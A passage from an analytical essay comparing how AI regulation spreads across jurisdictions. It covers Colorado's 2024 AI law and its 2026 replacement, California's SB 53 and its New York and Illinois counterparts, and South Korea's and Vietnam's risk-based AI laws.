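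The number of laws is also a poor measure of enforcement. South Africa passed its privacy act in 2013, but companies did not have to comply until July 2021. Brazil's law took effect in 2020, and its regulator imposed its first fine almost three years later, charging a small telephone marketing company 14,400 reais, or roughly $3,000. These delays look like a mild form of isomorphic mimicry, but both countries eventually created working regulators, so the mimicry may have been temporary.

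Enforcement has been patchy in Europe as well. The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under the GDPR in 2023, but noyb, an Austrian campaign group that brings privacy complaints, calculated from official figures that only about 1.3% of cases before the EU's data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The group has an interest in making regulators look weak, and some complaints have no merit or are resolved when the company fixes the problem. European countries had supervised data protection for decades, so the GDPR still began with experienced regulators, an advantage the AI Act does not have.

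### How many countries have followed

At least four countries (South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru) have adopted rules that, like the Act, sort AI systems by risk and put heavier duties on the riskier ones. Colorado passed a similar law in 2024, and Brazil's legislators have worked for years on a bill with European features. Canada's bill, which had a category of "high-impact" systems, lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. By late 2026, critics of the Act often said that hardly anyone had copied it, but there is no official register of copies, and the count depends on what qualifies as one.

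None of the four countries has reproduced the whole European structure of bans, high-risk procedures, standards, assessment bodies and a central office for general-purpose models, so the critics are right that the Act has not been copied in full. Their case is weaker if they mean that the Act has had no influence, because many of these texts use its vocabulary of risk levels, providers and deployers. However, shared vocabulary is weak evidence of borrowing, since a legislature could decide independently that software for choosing employees needs more care than a spam filter.

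The comparison with privacy law is also a little unfair to the Act, because European privacy rules spread over more than twenty years, starting with a 1995 directive, and the AI Act is only a little over two years old. But time may not close the gap, because the Act has no equivalent of the adequacy decision. A foreign company that sells a hiring tool in Europe has to meet the Act's requirements whatever the law at home requires, so its government can't give it access to the European market by copying the Act. The United States has also opposed international AI regulation. The Commission now seems unwilling to rely on imitation alone, and by November 2026 it was pressing for a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

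## American states: Colorado's European model and the copies of California's frontier law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on AI systems that make important decisions about people. It borrowed much of its design from the EU AI Act. The legislature replaced the law two years later, before any company had to comply. California's 2025 law on frontier developers is in force, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. States using either design faced a federal government that wanted them to regulate AI less.

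### What Colorado took from Europe

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, health care, insurance, legal services or essential government services. Like the EU Act, it called these systems high-risk and divided the duties between developers (the EU's "providers") and deployers. Deployers had to assess a system's effects, tell people it was in use and let them appeal.

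Some of the wording matches too. The EU Act exempts systems that perform only "a narrow procedural task", as Colorado's law did. Both texts also exempt software meant to "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", provided it does not replace a human assessment without proper review. The two legislatures are unlikely to have arrived at that phrase independently. The laws also define an AI system in nearly the same words, but this is weaker evidence of borrowing from the EU because both follow an earlier OECD definition.

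Colorado did not adopt the EU's product-safety procedure. Its law had no conformity assessment, CE mark or public register, and no duties for general-purpose models. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon noted in *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* that, unlike the EU Act, it did not ban any uses of AI. Its aim was also narrower. The EU Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights in general, while most of Colorado's duties dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects people because of race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics.

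The legislature replaced the European mechanisms with legal tools American lawyers already knew. Developers and deployers had to take "reasonable care", a standard from American accident law, to protect people from discrimination. The state attorney general would enforce the law as part of consumer protection, and individuals could not sue under it. A company accused of a violation could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the problem and was following a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's framework already existed, so Colorado did not have to wait for a committee to write new standards. However, the framework does not specify how much difference between groups is acceptable.

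Colorado's law was a fairly skilful translation, in Steiner-Khamsi's sense, of the EU's AI Act. But the legislature had no results to learn from, because the governor signed the law on 17 May 2024, four days before the EU's member states gave the AI Act their final approval.

### Two years of delay

Colorado borrowed from Europe, but its AI bill was also meant as a framework for other states or Congress. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic leader of the state senate, had worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut senator, on identical bills for their two states. Connecticut's governor then said he would veto his state's version. According to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), Rodriguez went ahead even though Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted a task force instead of a law. The bill passed the senate 28 to 7 and the house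 41 to 22.

Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies, signed the bill "with reservations". He wrote to legislators that it created a "complex compliance regime" and that different rules in each state could discourage innovation. He hoped it would start a national conversation and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, as Pluribus News reported in *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained in a letter it shared with The Colorado Sun (2024) that the process had been "rushed". The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill might not have enough guardrails.

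The duties were to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators tried to amend them in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session that Polis called partly for this purpose. They could agree only on a delay, to 30 June 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Meanwhile, Polis publicly supported a Republican proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed it.

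In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set out how the federal government would discourage and challenge state AI laws. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over its AI law, arguing that it compelled speech, regulated companies outside the state, was too vague and violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side. This was apparently the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to have a state AI law struck down, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

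The Justice Department argued that the law made companies discriminate by requiring them to prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. It also argued that the law allowed discrimination by exempting systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Instead of fighting the case at this point, Weiser joined xAI in asking the judge to freeze enforcement, and the judge agreed within hours, according to Cole in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. The freeze covered the 2024 law and any replacement passed in the same legislative session, and would last until 14 days after the court ruled on an injunction request that xAI had yet to file.

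The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later. The 2024 law had been enacted almost exactly two years earlier, and no company had ever had to comply with it.

### What the replacement kept

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the term "high-risk" and regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences important decisions. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

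| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Developer's information for deployers | Uses, limits, training data, and how it tested for bias and reduced it | Uses, limits, categories of training data and instructions |
| Developer's public statement | Required | Dropped |
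| Deployer's risk-management programme | Required | Dropped |
| Deployer's impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | Dropped |
| Notice before a decision | Normally given to each person directly | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's role, and the type and source of data | The system's role, within 30 days, with data details on request |
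| Correcting wrong data | Required | Required |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Dropped |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI | Required unless obvious | Dropped from this law |
| Time to fix violations | None guaranteed | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

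Suppose a supermarket chain in Denver buys the hiring tool from Lisbon, and the tool rejects a man because it has the wrong dates for his last job. Under either law, he could learn that software had influenced the decision, correct the dates and, in most cases, have a person review the rejection.

Now suppose the tool gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment, and so rejects many women who took time off to raise children. Each woman's data are correct, so the right to correct them doesn't help her. The 2024 law would have required the supermarket to look for this pattern every year and report any discrimination it found, but the 2026 law doesn't require anyone to look. A rejected woman can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, but she sees only her own rejection and may never suspect a pattern.

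Colorado's new law removed the main duty to check outcomes, so PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is too generous in describing the change as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, is more accurate. It lists what the law removed: the duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general.

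Still, parts of the new law are stronger. It defines human review as review by a trained person who has the power to overrule the system and who considers the evidence instead of simply accepting the software's answer. The law also makes developers and deployers share liability for discrimination according to fault, and voids contract terms that would shift the cost of one company's discrimination to the other, so the supermarket has a reason to ask questions before it buys the tool.

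The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees. The department has other staff who can help, but on that budget it will probably act on complaints rather than inspect systems itself.

It is also unclear when enforcement can begin. Weiser's office published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. Business groups wanted more time, and Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules. He also complained that the office had published no estimate of their cost. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. According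 to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, the court's freeze was still in place in October. If it continues into January, companies will have duties under the law, but the only official who can enforce them has agreed not to do so.

### Why Colorado repealed the 2024 law

On the whole, the legislature seems to have removed the expensive duties regardless of where they came from. It dropped the impact assessments and risk programmes, which look more European, but also the reasonable-care duty, which was American. It kept the division between developers and deployers, which resembles the EU's. Critics of legal transplants might still see the repeal as a European law failing in America. The lawsuit gives this some support, since free speech and equal protection limit American legislators in ways that don't apply to European ones. But no court ruled on xAI's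 claims, and the features that the Justice Department attacked came from American law, where lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether unintentional differences between groups count as discrimination.

That pattern fits industry lobbying, but lobbying alone does not explain why technology companies succeeded in 2026. They had objected to the reporting and accountability requirements from the beginning, and the 2026 rewrite removed most of them. The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026) described the rewrite as more industry-friendly. The same companies had failed to stop the bill in 2024 and to get the changes they wanted in 2025.

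Federal opposition fits the timing better. The Justice Department joined the lawsuit on 24 April, and 18 days later the legislature passed the replacement, which dropped the duty the department had attacked. But legislators also had reason to hurry because their session was about to end and the old law was due to take effect on 30 June. Polis had wanted a narrower law since he signed the first one, long before the executive order, and had set up a working group to propose changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) traces the new law to that group, but also gives weight to industry pressure and the lawsuit.

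Faults in the drafting probably contributed too. The 2024 law covered any system whose output assisted in an important decision and could alter it, which might include a great deal of office software. The 2026 law excludes trivial and clerical uses and lists more exceptions. Rodriguez was a lead sponsor of both laws, so even the first law's main author accepted that it needed rewriting. But the vague definition did not justify abolishing impact assessments, because legislators could have covered fewer systems and kept the duties for those.

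Most likely, Polis and the technology companies made some retreat probable from 2024, and the June deadline and the lawsuit determined when it came and perhaps how far it went. The record does not support a firmer conclusion. No one can tell whether the 2024 law would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost, because it never got past what Phillips and Ochs call the decision stage.

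### California's law and its copies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, grew out of the failure of a stricter California bill. That bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

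The heaviest duties apply to a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does when it finds one, and how it protects its models from theft. These risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report serious incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. Several leading developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, and one of them, Anthropic, endorsed the bill.

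New York started with its own bill. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's SB 53 became law. The act used a different test from SB 53's for which companies it covered, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators had agreed to amend it, and she presented the amended law as building on California's framework.

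| | California, SB 53 | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Same test as California |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, under another name | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | No | Yes | No |
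| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and state emergency officials | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
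| Start date | 1 January 2026 | Replaced before it took effect | 1 January 2027 |

New York thus replaced much of its own design with a borrowed one, but kept its faster deadline for reporting incidents and assigned oversight to a financial regulator, which is used to supervising large companies. The change weakened the law, since a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company covered, whereas the EU can fine companies up to 3%. But it also gave developers a single set of definitions to learn. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's normal deadline, so it can use one procedure for both states, although it has to send its reports to two offices.

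Illinois went further than either state. Its law, SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Newsom had vetoed a similar requirement in California, so one state can adopt a provision that was first proposed and rejected in another. The delay until 2028 is sensible because few auditors both understand frontier models and are independent of the companies they would check. In Germany, the chambers that examine apprentices existed before the modern training law, but Illinois has about a year and a half for a comparable profession to develop.

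### Shared wording in guidance for schools

Similar laws are only indirect evidence of copying, because legislators with the same problem may choose the same solution. Shared wording is stronger evidence. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues measured it in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (November 2026), a study of the advice on AI that state education departments give to schools. Unlike a law, this advice does not bind schools, but the study shows how American officials write when they all face a new technology at once.

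The researchers collected the latest guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico, 1,539 pages in all. They looked for copying in two ways, first by counting the places where one state's document cited another state's work. They found 61, about 5% of the 1,260 there would have been if every state had cited every other. In only eight did a state acknowledge taking something specific, as when Wisconsin presented material "borrowed from" Washington. The other 53 were footnotes or items in lists of resources. Fifteen of the 36 documents cited no other state.

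Citations don't show what officials copy without credit, so the researchers searched the documents by computer for identical ten-word sequences and found 6,239. They also used software to score how similar sentences were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Eighty-eight shared sentences scored at least 0.98, which means their wording was nearly identical.

The first of these totals makes the copying seem more extensive than it is, because the ten-word runs overlap. A copied passage of 50 words contains 41 of them, so a few long passages could produce a large share of the total. The figures also do not show who copied from whom. Two states may both have quoted a federal law or copied the same third document.

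The third document was often a template from TeachAI, an initiative that the education non-profit Code.org helped launch. Wyoming's guidance repeats the template word for word in places, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. TeachAI was among the most cited sources of any kind, appearing in 28 of the 36 documents. When states cited each other, they mostly cited early publishers such as Oregon, Washington and North Carolina, although only four cite California, which was the second to publish. Memon, who helped write Washington's guidance, and the other researchers conclude that the states depended on each other and on a few outside organisations more than the idea of fifty separate "laboratories" suggests.

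Local conditions had little visible effect on what the documents covered. States with more English learners or disabled pupils were no more likely to discuss those pupils. The exception was Native American pupils, who made up a median of 10.3% of enrolment in states whose guidance discussed tribal communities and 0.4% elsewhere. With only 36 documents, the study could have missed modest differences. Still, the pattern resembles what Steiner-Khamsi describes late in a policy's spread, when borrowers adopt a common text whether or not it addresses a local problem.

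Legislators can copy in the same way, and counting shared phrases would be a useful test of how closely Illinois followed California. But a statute has to get past opponents, lobbyists and a governor who may veto it, and guidance faces very few such obstacles. Wyoming's education department could adopt a template without opposition, while New York took about nine months to move from its own bill to California's.

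### Why California's law has spread further

California's SB 53 imposes lighter duties on far fewer organizations than Colorado's 2024 law would have. The Colorado law would have covered thousands of employers, banks, landlords and insurers, many of which had never written an impact assessment. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of very large companies, several of which already wrote the documents it requires. Complying is also easier when another state copies the law, because a developer that has published a framework for California can use most of it in New York. A Denver landlord would have had no such documents to reuse from California or Europe.

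The subject of California's law also helped it spread. Catastrophic risk divides American politicians less than racial and sexual discrimination does, and the Justice Department's equal-protection case against Colorado does not obviously apply to a law about biological weapons and AI models that escape human control. California also wrote its law in American legal terms, so New York had less to translate than Colorado did, although Colorado translated its European model competently and that did not save its law.

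Federal opposition could still extend to the frontier laws. xAI argued that Colorado was compelling companies to speak and regulating business outside its borders, and a developer could make both arguments against a state that orders it to publish a safety framework for a model trained elsewhere. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court and put pressure on states through federal funding, but it cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override the states, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The administration published a framework for federal legislation in March 2026. In November, the state laws were still going ahead. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, expected Colorado's replacement law to begin on 1 January, and New York had opened registration for frontier developers,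 according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers.

Three successful laws and one repeal are too few to show which of these reasons mattered most. The difference in success is also smaller than it looks, because Colorado will still have a law on automated decisions. Connecticut's governor stopped the twin of Colorado's bill in 2024, but the state now has an AI law that requires employers to say in layoff notices whether AI was involved.

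The spread of these laws also does not show that they work. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. Even with more time, their effects will be difficult to measure. The Sheffield Hallam researchers could compare English schools that used the Shanghai method with similar schools that did not. But there are only a few frontier developers, and most of them will have to follow all three laws, so there will be almost no comparison group.

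## South Korea and Vietnam: risk-based laws rewritten for national aims

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence on 1 March. Both follow the EU's AI Act in regulating AI by risk, but each government's own aims changed what the borrowed rules do. Both governments wanted their laws to help build a domestic AI industry, and Vietnam's government also wanted to keep control over what people publish.

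### Nineteen bills and three sets of duties

Korean legislators built the AI Basic Act from 19 separate bills rather than from a single foreign text. Members of the National Assembly had introduced the bills by late 2024. A committee merged them into one, and the full assembly passed it that December. The Act therefore supports research, data infrastructure and start-ups, gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis, and regulates some AI systems. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a review for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, reports that legislators say 80 to 90% of the Act promotes the industry.

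The regulatory part has three tracks. Andrew Eichen described them in a piece for an association of privacy professionals, drawing on the Act, its enforcement decree and the science ministry's guidelines.

| Track | What it covers | Who has the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Generative AI and high-impact AI | The company offering the product or service | Tell users in advance that it uses AI, label generated content, and put a notice people can see or hear on deepfakes |
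| High-impact AI | Systems in listed fields, such as energy, health care, transport, hiring and loans, that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights | The developer and the company offering the service | Plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users, plus human supervision and records kept for five years |
| High-performance AI | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet two other conditions | The developer | Manage risks throughout the model's life and report safety incidents within 24 hours |

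"High-impact" is the Korean term for high-risk. As an example of the second track, suppose a recruitment company in Seoul offers employers the hiring tool from Lisbon, which scores applicants and shows the best twenty. Before launch, the company has to decide whether the tool is high-impact and record its reasoning. Hiring is on the list, so the company moves to the second step in the guidelines and asks whether the tool could significantly affect people's rights.

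Whether the tool is high-impact depends largely on what the employer's staff do. If a manager with the authority to decide seriously reviews the tool's output and makes the final choice, the tool is generally not high-impact. If the manager just approves the ranking, it probably is. The company can ask the ministry for an opinion, but the opinion does not bind a court.

The EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but under Korea's guidelines, human review can exempt a tool from the high-impact duties. Officials read the category even more narrowly when the Act began. According to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, they described high-impact AI as fully automated systems and said that no service in Korea yet qualified, though driverless cars might later. On the ministry's reading, then, the most demanding rules for everyday uses of AI applied to nobody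 when they took effect.

### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The third track is for frontier developers. The decree sets its threshold as the total number of calculations a computer performs while training a model. Both Eichen and Lee describe the threshold as a number of operations per second, but that would measure the computer's speed.

Suppose a data centre has 30,000 chips and each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they need about 96 days to reach 10²⁶. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the same data centre would reach in less than ten days.

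A model above the 10²⁶ threshold is covered only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and could have widespread, serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. Its developer must update its risk assessments every quarter, using a team independent of those that build and sell the model. The developer must also send the ministry a first report of any incident within 24 hours, a second within seven days and a final one within 15 days. On paper, the 24-hour deadline is stricter than California's usual 15 days or New York's 72 hours. These duties can also apply to another company that substantially alters the model, for example by retraining at least a third of its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds.

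Jie reported that the government believed in January 2026 that no model anywhere met the conditions. It does not appear to have named one since. The computing threshold alone seems unlikely to have led to that conclusion. California's law uses the same figure, and its main duties fall on several companies. By late 2026 the strongest American models very probably exceed 10²⁶ operations. The ministry may be relying on the two other, much vaguer conditions, or on developers often not publishing their computing totals. Either way, a developer can't tell from the threshold whether Korea expects it to comply.

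The EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and California's law had taken effect three weeks before Korea's, so officials were wrong to call Korea's duties the first legal safety duties for frontier AI in the world.

### The decree, the grace period and the fine

The Act left many details to the enforcement decree. The ministry published a draft on 8 September 2025, after missing its June target, and Kyoungsic Min argued in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the draft made the law's regulatory part merely symbolic. The ministry could have used the decree to add fields to the high-impact list, but it added none. The compute threshold for frontier models was ten times Europe's. The government had also renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, which Min took as a sign that the government cared more about growth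 than oversight.

The ministry set a grace period of at least the first year, during which it will not impose fines, and wrote in its own documents that this would have the same effect as a moratorium on regulation. It is also holding off on investigations, except where AI has caused serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The ministry can still order a company to correct a violation.

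Even after the grace period, the largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if, among other tests, their annual revenue is at least 1 trillion won. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of revenue. The EU's 3% would come to 30 billion won, a thousand times as much. According to Jie, the ministry intends to fine companies only when they ignore an order. A company that cared only about money would be better off paying the fine than spending, say, 200 million won a year on risk management, unless the ministry could fine it repeatedly. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, which would cost far more, but the penalty for defying that order is the same fine.

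Many companies will probably comply anyway, because they have reputations to protect and some want government contracts. But those companies would have been the easiest to persuade without a law.

### The ministry's case and its critics

Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters that the aim was for people to use AI "with a sense of trust", not to stop its development. He acknowledged that the Act was unfinished, saying, "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going." This approach is reasonable for a technology that changes every few months, provided the government strengthens the law as it learns.

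The ministry also had evidence that small companies were struggling. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% did not feel ready to comply. Start-ups had an interest in saying so, but they were probably telling the truth, because the ministry had still not finished the decree weeks before the Act took effect. A year without fines also looks moderate next to one legislator's proposal to delay the Act until 2029.

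As Eichen reads the final guidelines, companies that use AI without building it must still adapt the developer's measures to their own service, and must arrange human supervision and keep records themselves. Min's criticism that these companies escape most responsibility, because they can rely on the developer's measures, was written about a draft and overstates the final position. Min's central charge looks right, because officials later said that neither the high-impact track nor the frontier track applied to anything.

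South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's vague wording would create loopholes. Lee gives the example of Grok, the xAI model that in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual ones. The AI Basic Act would only have required a label on the pictures. The example is weakened by another Korean law, which Lee also describes, that provides for up to five years in prison for making sexual deepfakes to distribute. But that law punishes the person who makes the picture, not the company that offers the tool.

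### The Act after ten months

Since January the ministry has mostly answered questions. Its help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), a report in a Korean technology newspaper. Companies were also waiting for two official notices on how to carry out the high-impact and frontier duties. The ministry had announced drafts in March and July, but the *Busan Ilbo* newspaper reported on 29 October that it had issued neither notice.

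The ministry is also rewriting its high-impact guideline. It hopes to publish the new version in January 2027, and by the middle of the year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The minimum grace period also ends in January, so the ministry could be free to fine companies before it has told them which systems count as high-impact. Officials have said they may extend the period.

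One gap concerns loans, which the Act names as a sensitive use. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), another Korean news report, describes a warning by the lawyer Kang Ji-won. A bank that builds its own software to screen borrowers could argue that it is neither a developer nor a company offering an AI service, because it provides its customers with loans, not AI. It might then decide that it need not tell applicants that software had assessed them. Kang did not claim that this reading was correct, and Eichen thinks the duty to give notice probably does apply. The question hardly arises under the EU text, because a deployer there is simply an organisation that uses the system.

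Legislators have amended the Act, mainly to encourage the use of AI. Since July, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when making purchases, and the government has had to support people who have difficulty using AI, the business newspaper *Edaily* reported. A further amendment in October requires projects to share training data built with government money, according to the news agency Newspim.

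Bills that would add safety duties have moved more slowly. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate dangerous models itself, another would make companies limit what AI agents are allowed to do, and a third would treat software that assigns work to employees as high-impact. None had passed by the time of the count. In November the presidential AI committee adopted the principle of clarifying companies' existing duties before adding new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). It made an exception for misuse that threatens lives or basic rights and that existing law can't deal with.

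Some of the changes businesses want would help the people the Act is meant to protect. The Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes in October. Developers currently only have to make an effort to give business customers the information they need to manage risks. The federation wants to make this compulsory in exchange for dropping the duty to publish safety measures on a website. This would give business customers, such as a bank's compliance staff, more information but leave the public with less.

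### Vietnam's three-month draft

In mid-2025 Vietnam's National Assembly passed a law on the digital technology industry that included some rules on AI. The government then drafted a separate AI law in about three months, less time than Colorado's legislature took to replace its own, and the assembly passed it on 10 December. The earlier AI rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and the new law replaced them two months later.

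Vietnam's government consulted companies, research institutes and foreign experts. But Le (2026), in *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*, reports that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that they had too little time to study the text. The timetable supports the complaint. The law took effect on 1 March, but the prime minister did not sign the decree with the criteria for classifying systems until 30 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam*. For two months, a company launching a new product had to classify it without the final criteria. Existing systems have a grace period of 12 to 18 months.

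The law requires providers to classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk and to notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before deploying a high- or medium-risk system. High-risk systems also need a risk assessment, human oversight, an entry in a national database and incident reports, and the ministry audits them routinely. The prime minister will update the high-risk criteria every year. That should help the law keep up with the technology, but a company planning a product over three years can't be sure which rules it will face at the end.

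Le and Do, in *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, call the law a clear case of the Brussels effect, because its risk levels and many of its concepts resemble the EU's. Vietnamese officials preferred Asian comparisons. In December Tran Van Son, of the ministry's institute for digital transformation, said that the law "ensures a higher safety level than South Korea's basic framework" and promotes development as strongly as Japan does. In a fairly subtle form of externalisation, he used Korea to show that Vietnam was being careful and Japan to show that it was not being too careful, even though the law's structure came largely from Brussels. His claim about Korea was premature, since Korea's Act had not yet taken effect and Vietnam had not set its high-risk criteria.

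The comparison with Japan suited the government's plans. The Communist Party's leader, To Lam, wants Vietnam to be a high-income country by 2045 and sees technology as one of the main ways to get there. The AI law provides for national computing infrastructure, a national database, training, and a development fund that gives companies financial help. Nguyen Duc Lam, an adviser at a policy institute in Hanoi, urged start-ups to consider more than the risk levels because the law offers small firms a good deal of support. Local companies were more worried that classification would delay their products.

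### Bans that also protect the state

Vietnam's prohibitions are much broader than the EU's nine bans. They cover using AI for unlawful purposes, deceiving or manipulating people with deepfakes, and spreading forged material that threatens national security or public order. Le and Do think the breadth is intentional and gives local authorities wide discretion to interpret the law.

Broad bans can protect ordinary people. Jeff Nijsse, a lecturer at RMIT University in Hanoi, told Le that systems able to make sexual images of people without their consent already violate the Vietnamese law. If he is right, Vietnam banned them about nine months before the EU did.

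But the first of these bans covers whatever else Vietnamese law forbids, which includes a lot of political speech. The Cybersecurity Law prohibits "toxic content", a category that runs from scams to criticism the authorities regard as anti-state, and a revised version that took effect in July also prohibits using AI to make unlawful deepfakes. In December 2025 a court sentenced Le Trung Khoa, a journalist living in Berlin, to 17 years in prison in his absence for material opposing the state. The indictment cited deepfakes of party and government leaders. The AI law was not yet in force, so it did not cause the conviction. But it gives companies a reason to help police such material, because a company that fails to label such a deepfake properly can now be liable as well.

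### Both laws beside the EU text

| | EU | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights within a single market | Promote the AI industry, with basic safeguards | Develop the economy, keep people in charge of important decisions and protect national security |
| Who classifies a system | The provider, which must register if it claims an exemption | The company, which may ask the ministry for an opinion | The provider, which must notify the ministry of medium- and high-risk systems |
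| Prohibitions | Nine defined uses | None in this Act | Broad, and tied to other laws |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the high-risk rules | Up to 30 million won, after the grace period | Liability depends on fault, and other laws provide prison terms for anti-state content |
| Regulator | National authorities that must be independent, and the Commission's AI Office | The science ministry, which also promotes the industry | The science ministry, with high-risk criteria set by the prime minister |

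The three laws are most alike on classification, since each lets the company classify its own system first. Vietnam's is arguably the strictest on this point because companies must report medium-risk systems to the ministry too. Korea's relies most on the company's judgment, as a company that decides its system is not high-impact only has to keep a record of why.

The Korean and Vietnamese laws differ most from the EU's AI Act in their choice of regulator. In both countries, the ministry that regulates AI must also promote the industry's growth, so every order it issues against a local company hinders that growth. The EU requires regulators to be independent, but member states do not always comply. Hungary, for example, chose a minister. In Korea, public bodies outside the science ministry can object, and the human rights commission has done so. Min expects Korea's data protection law, which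 has its own enforcement agency, to do more to control AI than the AI Basic Act will.

### Telling adaptation from dilution

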